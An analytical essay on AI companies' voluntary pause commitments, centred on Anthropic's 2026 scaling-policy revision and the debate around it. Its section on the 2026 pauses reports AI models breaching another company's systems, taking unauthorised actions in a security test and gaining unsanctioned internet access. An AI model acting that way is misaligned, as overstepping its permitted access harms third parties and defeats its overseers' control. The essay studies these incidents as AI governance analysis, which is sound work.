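Critics also had reason to doubt how willing Anthropic was to stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the policy on a podcast that October and described pausing, whether indefinitely or for a set period, as an extreme position that "doesn't make much sense to me either". In early 2025 a commenter concluded that voluntary policies were not "pauses done right", though policies enforced through international regulation might roughly be. Hubinger answered, correctly, that government action had always been the second step of his plan, but he claimed more for the voluntary policies in his title than his argument supported.

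### What the companies wrote

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements* survey, in August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 edition covers twelve. Of those twelve, METR counts nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six companies have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither.

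These counts make the policies look more alike than they are. NVIDIA qualifies with a passage that mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". xAI sets numerical thresholds, but they are lenient. Its criteria allow deployment if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

Six policies show the range of wording, as of December 2025:

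| Company | When development stops | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Development "must be paused" if the necessary level of security is out of reach | Which level a model needs |
| Microsoft | It "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | What counts as sufficient |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | It "will pause training" of a model at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, until that security is in place | Whether faster interim measures give the same assurance |
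| Meta | It "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and mitigation is impossible | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| OpenAI | At the Critical threshold, until it has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership makes all final decisions and may accept remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | No outright promise to halt; examples of when the risk is acceptable for going on | Whether the risk is acceptable |

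G42 (an AI company in Abu Dhabi), Microsoft and Anthropic used the firmest wording, stating a condition and then what they "must" or "will" do. Anthropic's policy was the most detailed. If interim measures failed, the company would withdraw the model, replace it with a weaker one and, if security was the problem, delete the weights. But even these companies judged for themselves whether the condition had been met.

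Meta's wording seems just as firm except for the word "uniquely", which could work as an inconspicuous escape clause. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable anything. Google's criteria similarly let the company find its security adequate if it matches what others apply to comparable models. If the whole industry had poor security, Google could meet that standard with poor security too.

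OpenAI's rule gives its leaders more discretion. Its earlier framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in the Carnegie Endowment primer, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. The later version requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Elsewhere the framework does require safeguards during development, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

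In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which drops the implied promise to pause even if other developers don't. The most detailed halting clause in METR's survey is therefore no longer in force.

### Did the early texts promise a pause?

After that change, people disagreed about what Anthropic had given up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the original aims were to make companies improve their protections urgently, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build shared knowledge of the risks. He called a substantial voluntary pause "not a core goal", though he allowed that a few developers far ahead of the rest might slow down somewhat. He wrote that he had never thought the model included getting responsible companies to slow down when others wouldn't. He argues that his earlier writing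 always relied on policy action and generally allowed for escape clauses.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that Anthropic broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Habryka's evidence. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to stop scaling or hold back new models if it could build them before it could meet the matching safety requirements. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

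Habryka doesn't make the same complaint about Karnofsky, whom he remembers describing a weaker kind of commitment. He also doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy, which he calls unworkable. He thinks a company can be right to abandon a promise and still be answerable for having made it.

Karnofsky's earlier writing mostly supports his account. In both 2023 and 2024 he said that regulation would be necessary, and in 2024 he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to hold back companies in a commercial race. METR's escape clause fits his account less well. It lets a company continue only in some scenarios, and only after trying every other option, which implies that the company should hold back alone in the other scenarios. METR's text describes a pause by default, with an exception that is hard to meet. This is weaker than an unconditional promise but stronger than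 what Karnofsky now describes.

Anthropic's first policy supports Habryka's claim better. A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* quotes its statement that other models posing catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy had an exception, but a critic at the time described it as covering a bad actor about to cause a catastrophe, a much narrower case than ordinary competition. The second version was more permissive. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

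Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also points out that the company could always revise the policy. METR had expected revisions too, and asked only that they not be rushed or opaque. But the right to revise a promise doesn't change what the promise requires while it is in force. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy instead of invoking an escape clause. It therefore never had to declare, as METR's clause would have required, that its own scaling was no longer safe, a claim Karnofsky did not believe.

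## Should a company promise to pause if its rivals do not?

Karnofsky thinks a company should not promise to pause if its rivals do not, and his main evidence is Anthropic's experience under such a promise. He began advising Anthropic on the policy containing the promise about a year after the company adopted the first version, and has worked mainly on that policy since joining full-time. In his account, the policy worked well where its requirements were hard but achievable, and badly where the company could not meet them.

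### What the old policy achieved

The clearest success was resistance to jailbreaks. ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop people with modest resources from getting help with weapons from its models. The company mainly used classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky says researchers gave these priority largely because of the policy. Staff also had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. These jobs fell to departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with the classifiers and notes that some other companies have adopted similar ones. Karnofsky believes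 Anthropic would not have got this far without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

The effects on security were mixed. Anthropic built up its security capacity faster and concentrated on protecting model weights, mainly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that they drew effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against Anthropic's own most skilled engineers, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the plausible reason that a jailbreak anyone could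 use was a likelier route to weapons help than theft of the weights. Still, the deadline was not very strict if Anthropic could narrow the requirement in the month it took effect.

The next triggers were much harder to prepare for. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state's chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons programme, and AI R&D-5 concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic had left the matching protections largely undefined, but Karnofsky says people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these triggers within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND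 called the highest security level it had defined "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Staff could therefore either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the triggers were far off. The policy also put pressure on how they judged risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached either trigger, it would have to stop or slow down alone, which would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but some of them were close. Two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research trigger, AI R&D-4. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy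 updates page that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and pressure can distort decisions of this kind the most.

### The grey zone

In its 2023 proposal, METR assumed that a company could recognise when a model became dangerous and then use this to persuade others. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake. He sees a potentially vast "grey zone" between the point where a company can no longer show that risk is low and the point where it can convince others that risk is high.

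His example is biological weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer show whether the risk was high or low. Trials with real people give better evidence, but as Anthropic points out, they take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results come in.

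Karnofsky mentions an unnamed, well-resourced randomised trial whose results were still to come, and Anthropic mentions an unnamed, extensive laboratory trial with ambiguous results. Both may be referring to the trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Even if it is a different trial, it illustrates the difficulty, because a null result with 153 people can't exclude a modest effect and doesn't apply to the stronger models that companies had released by then.

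A strict policy makes a company stop as soon as it can't show that its model is safe. Governments and rivals are unlikely to act until someone can show that models are dangerous. Karnofsky expects a long grey zone between these two points, and a company that kept its promise could be the only one paused for all of it. Models in the grey zone may still be dangerous, but he argues that a lone pause there would persuade few people and might not reduce the overall risk.

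### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

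Anthropic's list of what it will do itself is fairly modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and pursue a set of safety goals if a model reaches the automated research threshold. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. For the highest thresholds, this would probably require security against theft by state-level attackers, which the old policy presented as Anthropic's own obligation. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strict protections it could loosen if rivals were lax, and now starts with weaker ones it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

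Anthropic also added two kinds of public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that aren't hard commitments but on which the company publicly grades itself. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and proceeds partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This keeps much of the openness that METR's escape clause required but removes the presumption that the company should otherwise stop.

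Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already contained. Both apply only to models past the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
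- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic still makes if-then commitments to pause, but they now depend on what its rivals do. The first commitment will seldom apply in a close race. The second requires knowing what precautions rivals take internally, which Karnofsky says is very hard to find out. He expects the appendix to do little good or harm.

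Later versions have kept this structure. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The same version required that at least 200 employees receive an unredacted Risk Report, down from all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic relies on those readers to object if the public version leaves out too much.

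Karnofsky is betting that achievable goals will drive work without the threat of a pause, and some early evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on October 6 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of all outside participants in its reward programme, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of reaching it. The goal was demanding, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had been met.

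### Karnofsky's reasons against a lone pause

Karnofsky strongly disagrees with the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather stop but none dares to go first. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic would then lose influence if it paused, and its policy adds that responsible developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly argued that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to others, and that a useful one would need several leading companies and agreed rules for starting and ending it (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI argued that democratic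 governments must ultimately set the rules.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026, it would instead make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and make it easier for rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leading company is the most credible one to propose a collective slowdown, so a company that falls behind is less likely to bring one about.

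Karnofsky's remaining reason is that any binding commitment is useful only if its author can foresee the right conditions for it. He has very low confidence that anyone can do this for a pause by one company, because too much depends on the evidence and the political situation at the time. He thinks such a pause could become the right choice, both for its consequences and on other moral grounds, and he has a private document on when that might be. He also wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. These are significant concessions, but nobody can hold a company to conditions it keeps private, and rivals can't match those conditions.

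### Objections and replies

Habryka's main objection is that a promise the company can rewrite at any time is no commitment. In his view, the old policy left out the most important condition, that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think a pause was a good idea when the time came. He says the company should have called the policy an internal document, published for transparency, that promised outsiders nothing. Karnofsky replies that revising it was hard. He first pushed for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. However, the people who had trusted the promise had no say in whether Anthropic withdrew it. Karnofsky wants changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did, and wants people to judge them on their merits.

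A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that many people had relied on the promise, some of them when choosing careers. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what or who had made plans because of it. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, though outsiders could hardly have known that he did.

Another commenter rejected the idea that companies must accept the existing level of political will. The commenter argued that Anthropic's chief executive had helped make a pause seem unrealistic and should now say loudly that it is possible and desirable. Someone else replied that Anthropic was already building support by publishing its risks, inviting outside review and recommending rules for the industry. Williams and Freund partly agree with the critics. They argue that if collective action is the problem,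 Anthropic's own reasoning requires it to push harder for regulation than it has.

Karnofsky had seen "roughly no" appetite among policymakers for limits on the size of training runs, and thought this was a stronger objection to campaigns for an immediate pause than to conditional commitments. Hubinger's defence of such commitments had depended on governments making them binding, which he now thought extremely unlikely. Both were too pessimistic about how fast opinion could change. By September, more than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. It took a series of alarming incidents to produce the letter, but company staff then helped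 to create political will.

Critics also pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic. A binding promise to stop is a liability for a company preparing to sell shares. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Karnofsky's interest is a reason to be wary of his judgements that nobody can check, such as how rivals would respond to a pause. It is a weaker reason to doubt his account of the pressure over triggers, because that account doesn't make his employer look good.

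Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have constantly tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the promise openly and publish more. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open. They add that a report of unacceptable risk will attract less attention than a pause would have. They wanted firmer promises on matters within Anthropic's control, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

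Anthropic might instead have kept the old policy until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky thought that two incompatible plans would confuse staff, and that other companies would learn from a last-minute reversal to scrap their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. The second point is persuasive, but companies learn something similar from an early reversal.

Another remedy for distorted risk assessments was to let outsiders make them. In February Karnofsky considered this too experimental to require widely, partly because few candidates had both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model has passed the research threshold and the public report has significant redactions, and Anthropic normally judges whether both conditions are met. Karnofsky's reason is weaker now that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have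 evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Removing the threat of a pause also hasn't made Anthropic fully candid in public, since its August risk report was more reassuring than the private version.

METR now spends more of its effort on checking companies' claims than on proposing commitments. In the discussion of version 3.0, a METR staff member described its aims as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe and continually assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are. The staff member wrote that METR should "explain not persuade" and be ready to guide governments if they become more willing to act. These aims had been fairly constant, in the staff member's view, though METR might once have emphasised conditional commitments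 more. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's rewritten policy with a notice that listing is not endorsement. METR's reviews also partly address the grey zone, since an independent judgement that risk is rising may persuade people who would distrust a company's own warning.

### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, but two companies paused within months.

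| Company and period | What it paused | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks | Several models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a British government security test |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
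| Anthropic, November to January | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment first |

None of these companies announced that a model had crossed a capability threshold, so Karnofsky's prediction holds as he worded it. Incidents set off the first three pauses, perhaps because people can agree on an incident much more easily than on a test score. Once a model had broken into another company's systems, nobody had to settle whether it was capable of doing so. But a company that waits for incidents acts only after the kind of failure that if-then commitments were supposed to prevent.

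The November delay is harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's view of what companies will do. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that no incident prompted the delay, and that training the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic then had. This is the same reasoning as an if-then commitment, though no published trigger forced the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson also quotes him on a separate pause in releasing new frontier models, made because the classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.

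Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the company as deluded. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished one round of initial training and be using its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a pretence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

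Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now wants the law to impose limits that Anthropic no longer promises to adopt alone. Ortutay reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He prefers this to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

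Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's example encourages rivals to pursue superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". He agrees with Amodei, though, that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, a short delay does less harm than opponents of a lone pause assume, at least where China is the rival. Anthropic could then publish more of the conditions under which it would delay again. It may do some of this soon. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of research.
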